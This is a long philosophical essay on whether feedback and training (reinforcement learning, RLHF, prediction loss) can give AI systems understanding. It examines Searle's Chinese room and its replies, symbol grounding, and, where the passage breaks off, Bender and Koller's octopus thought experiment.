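# Can feedback produce understanding?

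## What feedback does to a system, and what the claim says

Feedback is information about the result of a system's action that changes what the system does next. Engineers use it to keep a room at a steady temperature. AI developers use it to turn a network of random numbers into a program that writes essays and solves olympiad problems. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether feedback can also make a system understand anything, and the question now matters in practice because people ask language models for legal and medical advice.

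Sceptics argue that no amount of feedback or optimisation, by itself, produces understanding. This claim ("the thesis" from here on) has no single author. It summarises a family of arguments that philosophers and computer scientists have reached by quite different routes, and some of these arguments are much stronger than others. Telling them apart requires knowing what feedback physically does to a system and what would count as understanding in that system.

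### From a thermostat to a learning system

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting on the dial, and switches the heater on if the room is too cold. The heater warms the room, and the thermostat measures again. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to a control-engineering textbook, defines feedback as this kind of loop, in which two or more systems influence each other. Control without such a loop is called "open". For example, a boiler on a timer burns for an hour every morning whether the house is freezing or already warm. The thermostat does better because it responds to the gap between the actual and desired temperatures, so it copes with disturbances nobody planned for, such as an open window.

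But the thermostat never changes its rule. After twenty winters it still does exactly what it did on leaving the factory.

Learning starts when the results of a system's actions change the rule it acts by. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a thermostat that must find its rule by trial and error. It gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the 70°F target, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, switching the heater on in a cold room earns more reward than switching it off, so the device settles on something like "on below 70, off above".

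Researchers call this reinforcement learning, and they call the rule a policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. At each moment the system observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and the goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Some methods build an explicit model of how the surroundings respond to actions, while others learn directly which actions lead to reward. Both have the same goal, which contains no term for understanding.

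A training signal is the quantity used to adjust a learning system's parameters, the numbers inside it that training can change. It can be a reward, as in the example below, or a measure of error, which researchers call a loss. Suppose a system has to answer a question with A or B. It has one parameter, x, which starts at 0. The probability that it picks A is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 0.5 at the start. The system happens to pick A, and the trainer gives it a reward of 1.

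How far should the parameter move? Lambert sets out a classic rule called REINFORCE, which multiplies the step size by the reward and then by a term for how sharply a nudge to the parameter would raise the (logarithm of the) probability of the action just taken. When this system picks A, that last term is simply 1 minus the probability of A. With a step size of 1:

new parameter = 0 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

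A parameter of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62. If the system picks A again and earns another reward, the parameter rises by 1 − 0.62 to about 0.88, and the probability becomes 0.71. A third reward makes it 0.76. The steps shrink as the choice nears certainty. Picking B for a reward of 0 would leave the parameter unchanged, though trainers usually subtract a baseline such as the average reward, so that a below-average result shifts the parameter to make that choice less likely.

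Two features of this toy example matter for everything that follows. First, the reward contained no information about the question. The arithmetic would have been the same if A had been "Paris" or the left-hand lever in a cage. Second, the system had to pick A before the trainer could reward it for A. If its probability of picking A had been zero at the start, it would still have been zero after a million rounds.

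### How developers train language models

A language model is the same sort of system, with billions of parameters instead of one. Its developers usually train it on several signals in turn, which measure very different things.

The first is prediction error. In pretraining, the model goes through an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at certainty it is 0. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss. The loss measures how well the model predicted what somebody wrote, not whether the writer was right, so a well-predicted falsehood lowers it as much as a well-predicted truth. This process fits the broad definition of feedback,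 because the model does something and the result changes what it does next. One could still object that the model's guess has no effect on the text, whereas the thermostat warms the room. One could also reserve the word "feedback" for rewards, but then the thesis would not cover the stage of training that uses most of the data.

RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts from a model that has been pretrained and then trained on examples of questions with good answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, they commonly assume a Bradley–Terry model of the choices, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends on the difference between the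 two scores. On the usual scale, an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then adjust the language model toward high-scoring answers, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. The score is a prediction of human preference, which Lambert calls a proxy, and too much optimisation against a proxy causes familiar problems. For instance, raters tend to like longer answers, so models trained on their choices became long-winded.

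With verifiable rewards, an automatic check replaces the reward model. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short script extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77, regardless of the working. Another example asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the check tests whether it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Developers sample many answers to many problems, adjust the parameters to make the passing answers more likely, and go back over the same problems, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. Lambert reports that the gains carry over to questions the model has never seen, including some in other domains. The reward depends only on whether the output passes the check, so a function that stored just the three Fibonacci values would earn the same reward as one that could compute them all.

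### What "understanding" means here

Someone who knows what the sentence "the sky is blue" means has *semantic* understanding of it. Someone who knows why the sky is blue, well enough to work out how it might look above a different atmosphere, has *explanatory* understanding. The conscious experience of grasping something is *felt* understanding. People often have one kind without another. A four-year-old can know what the sentence means without knowing why the sky is blue. Students can feel that they understand the material and then fail the exam, and Chen, Grimm and colleagues note in *Machine understanding* that the sense of understanding is not a reliable guide to actual understanding.

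For the semantic sense, the hard question is what connects a word to the thing it stands for. A person's word "strawberry" is about strawberries partly because that person, or somebody they learned from, has encountered them. Chen and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether language models inherit this connection from the people who wrote their training text. Critics say it requires bodily contact with the world or an intention to communicate. Human feedback complicates this disagreement because a rater who has eaten strawberries and marks down a false description of one adds a causal path from the fruit to the model's later outputs.

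The explanatory sense is easiest to see in two imaginary programs that Chen and colleagues use. Both predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements. EQUATION calculates ½ × *g* × *t*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. EQUATION ignores air resistance, so on a certain test it gets 76% of the answers right while LOOK-UP gets 83%. LOOK-UP therefore understands falling objects better if the test score *is* the understanding. But if the score is only evidence of understanding, there is a strong case that EQUATION understands them better, because it contains the relation between time and distance and gives sensible answers for times that nobody measured.

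A training signal is a kind of score, so this disagreement bears directly on the thesis. If understanding a subject is nothing more than performing well across a wide enough range of cases, including new ones, then the thesis is false as soon as training produces that performance. If performance is only evidence of understanding, then training can raise the score while making it worse evidence. This is how Chen and colleagues apply Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

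Real cases are less tidy than LOOK-UP and EQUATION. AlphaFold 2, a deep learning system from 2020, has predicted the three-dimensional structure of more than 200 million proteins, most of them very accurately as far as anyone can check. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that one could perhaps say it understands protein folding. That would have to be explanatory understanding, and we can fairly consider the suggestion without first settling whether AlphaFold 2 grasps the meaning of any word or has experiences.

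Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. Chen and colleagues give an example that suggests it does. A person can know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, then see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn and feel that they hadn't really understood it before. If "understanding" means this felt kind, then the claim that feedback can produce understanding is a claim about consciousness. There is no accepted way to measure consciousness in a machine, so it would be odd to treat a benchmark result as confirming or refuting that claim.

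(On many accounts understanding also comes in degrees, in which case "does it understand?" may be the wrong shape of question to begin with.)

### What the claim could mean

The strongest version of the thesis is that feedback cannot produce understanding even in principle, because all it does is adjust numbers, shape behaviour or rearrange symbols. The best-known argument of this type is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word of them.

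If an argument like this works, "no amount" is the right phrase. Adding even numbers shows how such an argument can work. However many you add, you never get an odd number, because the sum of two even numbers is always even. Each addition preserves the property, so any number of additions does too. A defender of the thesis needs an equally tight reason why an update to a system without understanding must always leave it without understanding. The fact that moving a probability from 0.5 to 0.62 produces no understanding is not enough, because many steps together can produce what no single step does, just as many bricks make a house.

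According to a more modest version of the thesis, the particular signal a system receives lacks information that understanding requires, but there is nothing wrong with feedback itself. The octopus test, a thought experiment about a clever octopus learning English by tapping an undersea cable, is an argument of this kind about text and meaning.

The words "no amount" matter here too, as the Fibonacci check shows. The function that computes every Fibonacci number and the function that stores three of them both pass the tests on 0, 1 and 10, however many times we run them. Repetition can't separate two candidates that the signal scores identically, but adding one new test, such as input 11 with the correct output 89, makes the stored list fail. An argument from missing information therefore always applies to a specified signal. It holds for any quantity of that signal, but not necessarily for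 a richer one. Someone who shows that text alone leaves meaning undetermined still needs a separate argument for text plus images, text plus a robot's arm, or text plus a human rater who corrects mistakes.

Third, the thesis may be an empirical generalisation that current methods tend to produce systems that answer correctly without understanding. There is decent evidence for some version of this. Chen and colleagues point out that even the top-performing models overfit to commonly used benchmarks and struggle when the data shift slightly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a milder diagnosis. Freeborn counts a system as understanding some property of a target when it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the target in a stable way and supports reliable prediction. He argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard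 but generally fall short of the scientific ideal, because their internal symbols don't match the target's structure, they don't explicitly reduce complicated facts to simpler ones, and they connect different phenomena only weakly. A reader could accept all of this and reject both of the stronger readings.

On the empirical reading, "no amount" only adds emphasis. If every model so far has fallen short, then the amounts and kinds of signals used to train those networks were not enough, but ten times as much, or next year's methods, might be. The evidence also changes quickly. One of Beisbart's examples is a version of Google's Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. This doesn't show that the system understood the mathematics, but anyone who had defended the thesis by saying that trained systems can't solve olympiad problems would have needed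 different evidence.

### Feedback alone, and feedback acting on a suitable system

That leaves the words "by itself", which do more work than they seem to.

The claim worth arguing about is that no system, however it is built, could come to understand anything through feedback. The weaker claim, that some systems could not, is true but uninteresting, because nobody disputes it. Rewarding a stone does not change it. A factory-set thermostat has no parameters for a reward to change. A system that only chooses between A and B has one parameter, so the most it can acquire is a preference between them.

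How much a learner gains from feedback depends on the form of the learner. Suppose one learner can only make predictions of the form ½ × *g* × *t*², with *g* as its single adjustable parameter. If a ball falls 4.9 metres in one second, the prediction error adjusts *g* until it reaches 9.8. The learner then predicts a fall of 44.1 metres in three seconds, which is correct if air resistance is ignored, though it has never observed a fall of that length. A learner that fills in a table, given the same measurement and error signal, ends up with one entry and no prediction for three seconds. One measurement was enough for the first learner because its form already supplied the rest of the law.

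A defender of the thesis will say that the designer, not the feedback, deserves the credit, because the designer put the physics in. That seems right for this learner. The answer is less clear for a large neural network that arrives at something like the law even though its designers put in no physics. Whether networks do this is an empirical question.

Lambert's account of current practice shows the same dependence in language models. Textbook reinforcement learning starts from a random policy, as the learning thermostat did, while RLHF starts from a pretrained model that can already do a lot. Verifiable rewards work only on problems that the model sometimes solves. If it always succeeds or always fails, every attempt gets the same reward, so there is no direction in which to move the parameters. The A-or-B system that never picks A has the same problem. Many developers therefore sample,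 for example, sixteen answers to each problem beforehand and keep only the problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Lambert also notes signs that this style of training became workable only with the leading models of about 2024 and later, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability before the rewards can improve it.

Pretraining also works by feedback, since it begins with random parameters and adjusts them in response to prediction error from start to finish. So even if a system gained most of its abilities before it received human ratings, it doesn't follow that feedback contributed little. Someone who says that human ratings alone could never make a system understand may well be right, but that wouldn't show what ratings can do when they are added to pretraining, in a network of a certain design, on text that people wrote about the world. The universal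 thesis has to rule out every such combination. It also has to deal with children, who have brains shaped by evolution and get a great deal of correction from parents, teachers and their physical surroundings. If children come to understand things, a defender of the thesis must explain what the brain supplies that no artificial system could.

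## The argument that no program understands, applied to a program that learns

The philosopher John Searle argued that brains cause understanding through their particular biology, as stomachs cause digestion, and that no program can substitute for that biology. He made his case against the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose program answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he did not, because Schank's team had given it a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story, a position Searle named "strong AI".

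In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which is meaningless squiggles to him, and a set of rules in English. The rules identify the symbols purely by shape and tell him which ones to hand out in response to which others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "the story", another "the questions", and what he hands out "the answers". Eventually the rules get so good that his answers match a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside both sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones, although for the Chinese he does everything that a computer running the program would do. Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

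Searle expected the objection that understanding comes in degrees, and he agreed that it does. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he understood no Chinese at all, and he thought the computer didn't either. He also accepted that machines can think, since he regarded human beings as machines that think, and he left open whether Martians or some artificial device might think using a different chemistry. He denied only that anything understands just because it runs a certain program.

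Discussions of language models still tend to start with the Chinese room argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as the classic sceptical case and describes the field as deeply divided on whether these models understand what they read and write.

### The argument in numbered steps

Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the reasoning as three axioms and a conclusion:

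1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The first axiom means that a program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form. You could run it on silicon chips or, in Searle's example, on old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills. The second axiom means only that thoughts are about things. A thought about an election is about the election, whatever words go through the thinker's head.

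The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which Searle supports in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He says the Chinese room demonstrates it, and he also says it is a logical truth. The room is only an illustration if the premise is a logical truth, but if the room is the evidence, we need to know whether we can infer anything about the rest of its contents from one person's ignorance of Chinese.

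To show that the axiom is a logical truth, he tries to imagine its opposite. Suppose he gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as moves in a chess game, while somebody looking through the window decides that they are stock-market predictions. Nothing in the shuffling itself makes the symbols about hamburgers rather than bishops. (Whether training could rule out the rival readings belongs to the symbol-grounding problem, which has a literature of its own.)

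### Letting the person correct the rulebook

Searle's person follows the rules but never changes them. Modern language models get their rules through training, so suppose the person also does the training.

Suppose the person in the room has a few billion numbers instead of a rulebook. For each Chinese symbol that comes in, the person looks up some of the numbers, multiplies and adds, and uses the result to choose which symbol to hand out. Someone outside who reads Chinese sends back a slip marked 1 for a good answer or 0 for a bad one. Instructions in English explain how to use the slip to correct the numbers slightly, with the same kind of calculation that moved the A-or-B system's parameter from 0 to 0.5. After a huge number of slips, the Chinese speakers outside start getting sensible replies. The person still can't tell the symbol for "hamburger" from the symbol for "Tuesday", and doesn't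 know that the slips are grades.

If Searle's reasoning is sound, it covers this room too. He wrote that he could have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing, and the two books together are a longer program. The second book never changes, and it treats the numbers in the first book as data, as a spreadsheet program treats the figures in its cells. A person can follow both books without knowing Chinese, which is all the thought experiment requires. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, applies the argument to trained neural networks and notes that Searle meant it to cover every possible AI program.

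A defender of the thesis could argue that every correction to the numbers is a formal operation that turns one formal system into another, so even a trillion corrections leave a formal system, just as sums of even numbers stay even. It follows that the trained network is still formal, but concluding that it still doesn't understand requires the third axiom. If that axiom is true, the amount of training is irrelevant. If it is false, we have shown only that a trained network is still a computer program, which nobody disputed.

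Critics have two reasons for thinking that training changes the case, and the first concerns where the rules come from. Searle held that any meaning a computer's symbols seem to have is really in the minds of its programmers and users. That is plausible when a Chinese speaker has written the rulebook. In the learning room, nobody wrote down what any squiggle stands for, and the numbers suit Chinese because they were adjusted using graded answers. Human understanding still plays a part, because the graders know Chinese, but no author put the meanings in. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) remarks on how strange it is that translation systems that teach themselves from bilingual text seem to partly realize Searle's scenario.

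Their other reason is that the slips come from outside. A grader who has eaten hamburgers marks down an answer that describes them as a kind of fish, so the numbers come to depend indirectly on facts about hamburgers. Someone could accept that syntax by itself is never enough and add that a trained system has more than syntax, because it has a history of correction by the world. Searle would probably answer that a slip is one more squiggle to the person who receives it. He says the same about cameras, as we'll see, and in both cases he relies on what the person knows.

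### Whether the person is the right place to look

The most common objection to Searle's original Chinese room argument is the "systems reply," which holds that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the person in the room does not. The person is one component of that system, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols.

Searle responded by imagining that the person memorises the rules and the symbols, does every calculation in his head and works outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. With a trained network, he would have to memorise billions of numbers and revise them in his head after every grade, but the argument only needs this to be possible in principle.

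I think few steps in the argument are as weak as this one would be if it had to stand alone.

Searle's reason is that the system is now just part of the person, so it can't understand anything he doesn't. But parts of a person can do things the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the philosopher Jack Copeland's example: modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that let us catch cricket balls, though most people who catch them couldn't solve a tensor equation on paper.

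Searle also argues that the part of him that handles Chinese knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle", and has no idea that any symbol refers to hamburgers. That may be true, but it is the point in dispute. Searle fairly objects that the only evidence that this part of him understands is that it gives the right answers. If inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough, he says, his stomach would understand things too. A defender of the systems reply can require much more, such as the ability to discuss a story about a restaurant, which no stomach has.

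The philosopher David Cole imagines the people outside asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies won't give Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. So if anybody understands the questions, it is somebody other than Searle, and his sincere report that he understands nothing doesn't show that nobody does. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that understanding could accompany a person's calculations without touching that person's own consciousness. The idea is strange, but so is a man who has memorised a program the size of a language model, so its strangeness is weak evidence against it.

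*Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room* argues instead that once Searle has memorised the program, he does speak Chinese, so he needs a separate reason to deny that he understands it. His reason is that he couldn't explain in English what he had just said in Chinese. But this shows only that whatever handles the Chinese is not connected to whatever handles the English.

Training makes the person an even worse guide to whether the room understands. The learning room produces gibberish before the first slip arrives and fluent Chinese after the last one. The person understands nothing at either point, and would understand nothing whatever happened to the numbers, so we can't use the person's lack of understanding to tell which rooms understand. Searle would say that the person never understands because no room does. He could be right, but we would need a different test to find out.

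Gottfried Leibniz met the same difficulty three centuries ago when he imagined a thinking machine large enough to walk into, like a mill. Inside, you would find parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception, so he concluded that perception must belong to something without parts. A visitor to an equally large brain would see neurons releasing neurotransmitters and nothing that looked like a thought. Searle believed that brains think, so he couldn't accept that failing to find understanding among the parts proves there is none.

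*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) sensibly concludes that "the system doesn't understand" does not follow from "the person doesn't understand", but that after the Chinese room, anyone who says a symbol-manipulating system understands has to give a positive reason. This puts the burden of proof on them, but it doesn't come close to showing that no amount of training could meet that burden.

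### Robots and brains made of pipes

Other critics concede that the program in the room understands nothing, but propose putting the computer in a robot that can see through a camera and hammer nails with its arms. The robot would get much richer feedback than slips of paper provide, and could learn what a hamburger is roughly as a child does.

Searle first observes that anyone who makes this "robot reply" concedes that understanding takes more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he knows neither fact. He is still matching symbols by their shapes, so he argues that the robot has no thoughts about anything.

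Searle's two points are in tension. If causal contact with the world goes beyond syntax, an axiom about syntax alone doesn't settle whether the robot understands. To show that it doesn't understand, Searle has to rely on the ignorance of the person inside it, and little follows from that, as we have just seen. The same reasoning applies to a network whose numbers depend on graded answers.

In the "brain-simulator reply", a program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out at the far end. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of the firings without the brain's power to cause thoughts, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

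Whether the comparison works depends on what understanding is like. A simulated storm contains no water, but a simulated pocket calculator gives you the actual sum. Simulating understanding isn't enough if understanding is like a storm, but if it is more like adding, a good enough simulation actually understands. Searle would reply that the calculator's sums are sums only for the people who read them, which takes us back to the third axiom.

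He also considered the replies in combination. He agreed that if a robot had a simulated brain and behaved just like a human being, we would find it irresistible to credit it with understanding. But he thought we should stop doing so as soon as we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

Searle's argument concerns systems that are supposed to understand solely because of the program they run. He lists learning among the things that a brain's biology makes possible, and nothing he says prevents an artificial device with equivalent powers from learning too. So his argument leaves open whether a system built some other way could come to understand through feedback.

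### The Chinese gym and the luminous room

By 1990 researchers were training neural networks in earnest, and Paul and Patricia Churchland thought this changed the argument. A neural network has layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Churchland and Churchland (1990) explain in *Could a Machine Think?* that you can train one on examples of inputs with their correct outputs, adjusting the strengths until the network does what you want, even if you couldn't have written down the rule yourself. They argued that such a network doesn't manipulate symbols by rules at all, so the Chinese room argument doesn't apply to it.

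Searle replied with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English and who act as the units and connections of a network. With suitable adjustments the gym could answer questions in Chinese correctly. Yet nobody in it would know any Chinese, and he saw no way for the whole gym to learn what a Chinese word means. (The idea was not entirely new. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium passing binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours, and find out the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.)

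He added that a machine working one step at a time can compute any function a parallel machine can. He was right about this. Developers train networks on digital computers, and one person with a pencil and enough time could do the same arithmetic, so the learning room is a fair description of training.

The Churchlands were right, though, that it doesn't matter if no person in the gym understands Chinese. No neuron in Patricia Churchland's brain understands English, although she does. They also objected that the gym was far too small. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 10³ connections each, so a full simulation would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If such a system were ever built, they argued, the reasonable default would be to assume that it could think.

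The Churchlands' best-known objection is to the third axiom. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who waves a magnet about in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this makes electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that forces by themselves can never constitute light. The critic is wrong, because the room stays dark only because the hand moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to make waves that an eye can detect. In the same way, the Churchlands say, the Chinese room may look "semantically dark" to us only because we know so little about what meaning consists of.

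They argued that Searle wasn't entitled to his axiom, because it already contains most of his conclusion, and that only further research could settle the matter. They still didn't believe that the room understands Chinese.

Searle thought the analogy failed. Light is a matter of physical causes, whereas formal symbols can cause only the next step in the program. He argued that if the Churchlands meant abstract symbols, there was nothing for research to discover. If they meant the physics of a particular computer, they had given up strong AI, which holds that the hardware doesn't matter.

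Functionalists take a position between these two. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of the material that plays it. A *running* program is a real pattern of causes and effects, and the same pattern can occur in chips, in pipes or in a gym. On their view, this pattern matters, rather than the abstract string of symbols or the chemistry of silicon. They may be wrong, but Searle's dilemma doesn't show that they are, and neither does calling the third axiom a logical truth.

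### A rulebook that nobody wrote

Kim (2026), in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, offers an explanation of why the Chinese room seemed so convincing. Some thought experiments get their force from the structure of a situation. Whether to sacrifice one person to save five is just as hard a choice if the threat is a self-driving car instead of a trolley. Others depend on a picture of how something works, and Kim puts the room mostly in this group. We picture someone looking up rules in a book that a designer wrote in advance and never revises, in which "mountain" and "river" are unconnected marks. We also picture a process with no access to what it is doing.

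That was a reasonable picture of AI in 1980, but it poorly describes a trained network, where related words acquire related internal representations. Kim's examples include a small network trained on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms that nobody had programmed and that appeared nowhere in its training data.

Kim says that the paper doesn't refute Searle, and it doesn't refute any of the numbered steps in his argument, though it may make the argument less appealing. None of the steps mentions a fixed or hand-written rulebook. The first axiom requires only that programs be formal, and the learning room's rulebook is still formal even though nobody wrote it and it changes after every grade. Searle could accept everything Kim says about Fourier transforms and still question whether the room understands anything.

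But the argument was persuasive partly because of the room's appeal. If we accept the third axiom because we feel that the room obviously contains no understanding, and we feel this because we picture a dull book of unconnected rules, then the axiom has lost support for systems that are nothing like that picture. Kim's observation doesn't affect the axiom if it is a logical truth. So a defender of Searle can answer Kim by giving up the room as evidence, but must then prove the axiom some other way.

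The picture may have been misleading from the start. A Chinese speaker outside could ask for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567, or of any other two numbers. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that no finite book could list all the answers, so a rulebook that passes the test must contain procedures that generalise. It would have to resemble EQUATION, the program that calculated how far an object falls, rather than LOOK-UP, which used a stored table. This is also a problem for Kim's claim that Searle's rulebook captures almost none of the world's structure, because a book that could do what Searle stipulated would have to capture a lot of it.

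*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the bolder claim that generative AI allows us to reject some of Searle's assumptions on empirical grounds. But fluent chatbots confirm his main assumption, that a program could converse like a native speaker.

### Whether understanding has to feel like something

Bishop imagines someone telling the person in the room a joke. If the joke is in Chinese, the person may write an appropriate reply but never finds it funny, whereas the same joke in English makes them laugh. Bishop concludes that real understanding has a felt component, which the room lacks. He quotes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who holds that it "feels like something to know" a thing, and that without feeling we would be robots acting *as if* we knew and meant things, no matter how much we could do.

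Searle also moved in this direction. In 2010 he said the room had shown that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support the new wording. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

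The room is an odd place to look for a link between consciousness and understanding. As Kim observes, the person in it is fully conscious and doesn't understand Chinese, so consciousness alone isn't enough for understanding. Whether it is *necessary* is a question about the rest of the system, and neither the person's lack of amusement nor their lack of Chinese settles it.

In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a 2026 blog post built around his conversations with chatbots, Harnad writes that he is as confident that today's language models don't feel as he is that people and most animals do. He attributes this confidence to empathy, not to an argument. But he also says that evolution gave us no protection against things that talk like humans but aren't human, since our ancestors never met any. If our instincts are that unreliable when a chatbot seems to have feelings, it is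 hard to see why we should trust them when it seems to have none.

Masley (2026) takes the opposite view in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, arguing that understanding mostly doesn't need feeling. He uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between *phenomenal* consciousness, which is what it is like to be you, and *access* consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that most thinking and understanding depend on neither, and that the rest depends only on access consciousness, which current AI models can reproduce. He doesn't claim that these models have experiences.

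Masley points out that only people and animals used to lift things, yet nobody minds our saying that a forklift lifts a crate. The forklift really does lift it, because lifting just means getting the crate off the ground. Searle compared talk of machines understanding to saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open, which we don't mean literally. For explanatory understanding, Masley's comparison seems better. We can check whether a system works out how the sky would look above a different atmosphere without asking what working it out feels like, and people understand most sentences in a newspaper without any noticeable feeling of comprehension.

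Someone who thinks understanding must be felt will answer that those readers are conscious throughout, and that a system with no experience would be a different case. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding must be felt even in humans. Kim cites David Bourget, who argues that grasping something has a felt character that can't be reduced to anything else, and Stephen Grimm, who analyses understanding as an ability to see how things depend on one another, which an unconscious system might in principle have. If Bourget is right, feedback produces understanding only if it produces, or acts on, something that has experiences, and we can't learn whether it does from the person in the room or from the quality of the answers.

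## The argument that the training signal does not determine meaning

Searle could treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves because nothing in his rulebook tied them to anything else. A learner is also corrected when its answers are wrong, and enough correction might determine what the symbols mean. Several linguists, philosophers and computer scientists think that some kinds of training never could, because the training signal fits more than one meaning equally well. Their arguments are about information, so they don't depend on what a person inside the system would notice.

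### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. He thought this would be difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since scholars have deciphered dead languages by drawing on a language they knew and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, and he held that a purely symbolic computer program is in that position. In his view, the program's symbols have meaning only as the words in a book do, because readers understand them.

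Grounding is what connects a representation to the thing it stands for. Harnad proposed building it up from the senses. He didn't think connecting a camera to a finished symbol system would supply it, because working out which objects a symbol refers to is most of what a mind has to do. In his account, a learner first forms internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on its retina, which let it judge whether two horses look alike. To recognise something *as* a horse, it also needs a detector that responds to the features separating horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" is then a name for whatever sets off the detector. Once the learner has enough such names, it can learn others from sentences. For example, if it can already recognise horses and stripes, it can learn what a zebra is by being told that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

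Harnad thought that learners must acquire most of these detectors from experience, and he suggested neural networks as the mechanism. Feedback is therefore a large part of the solution proposed in the paper that named the grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed only at symbolic AI and was hopeful about a solution, whereas Searle's argument covers neural networks as well. But a network trained only on text has no sensory input from which to learn such detectors. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends Harnad's point to this case, arguing that words are symbols too, so a library of text is no better grounded than the dictionary.

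### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), apply this worry to language models. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as ink marks, pixels or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use *e* to convey. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*.

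Listeners do this by combining what they know of the speaker and the situation with a second relation, C, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same on every occasion. In both relations, one half of each pair lies outside language. A text corpus contains only the expressions, so learning M from it looks like trying to work out who owns each phone number from a list of numbers alone.

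That comparison makes the conclusion seem inevitable, but it assumes that sentences are as arbitrary as phone numbers. Most of the later debate is about whether that assumption is true.

Bender and Koller illustrate their claim with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns and eventually predicts B's replies very accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

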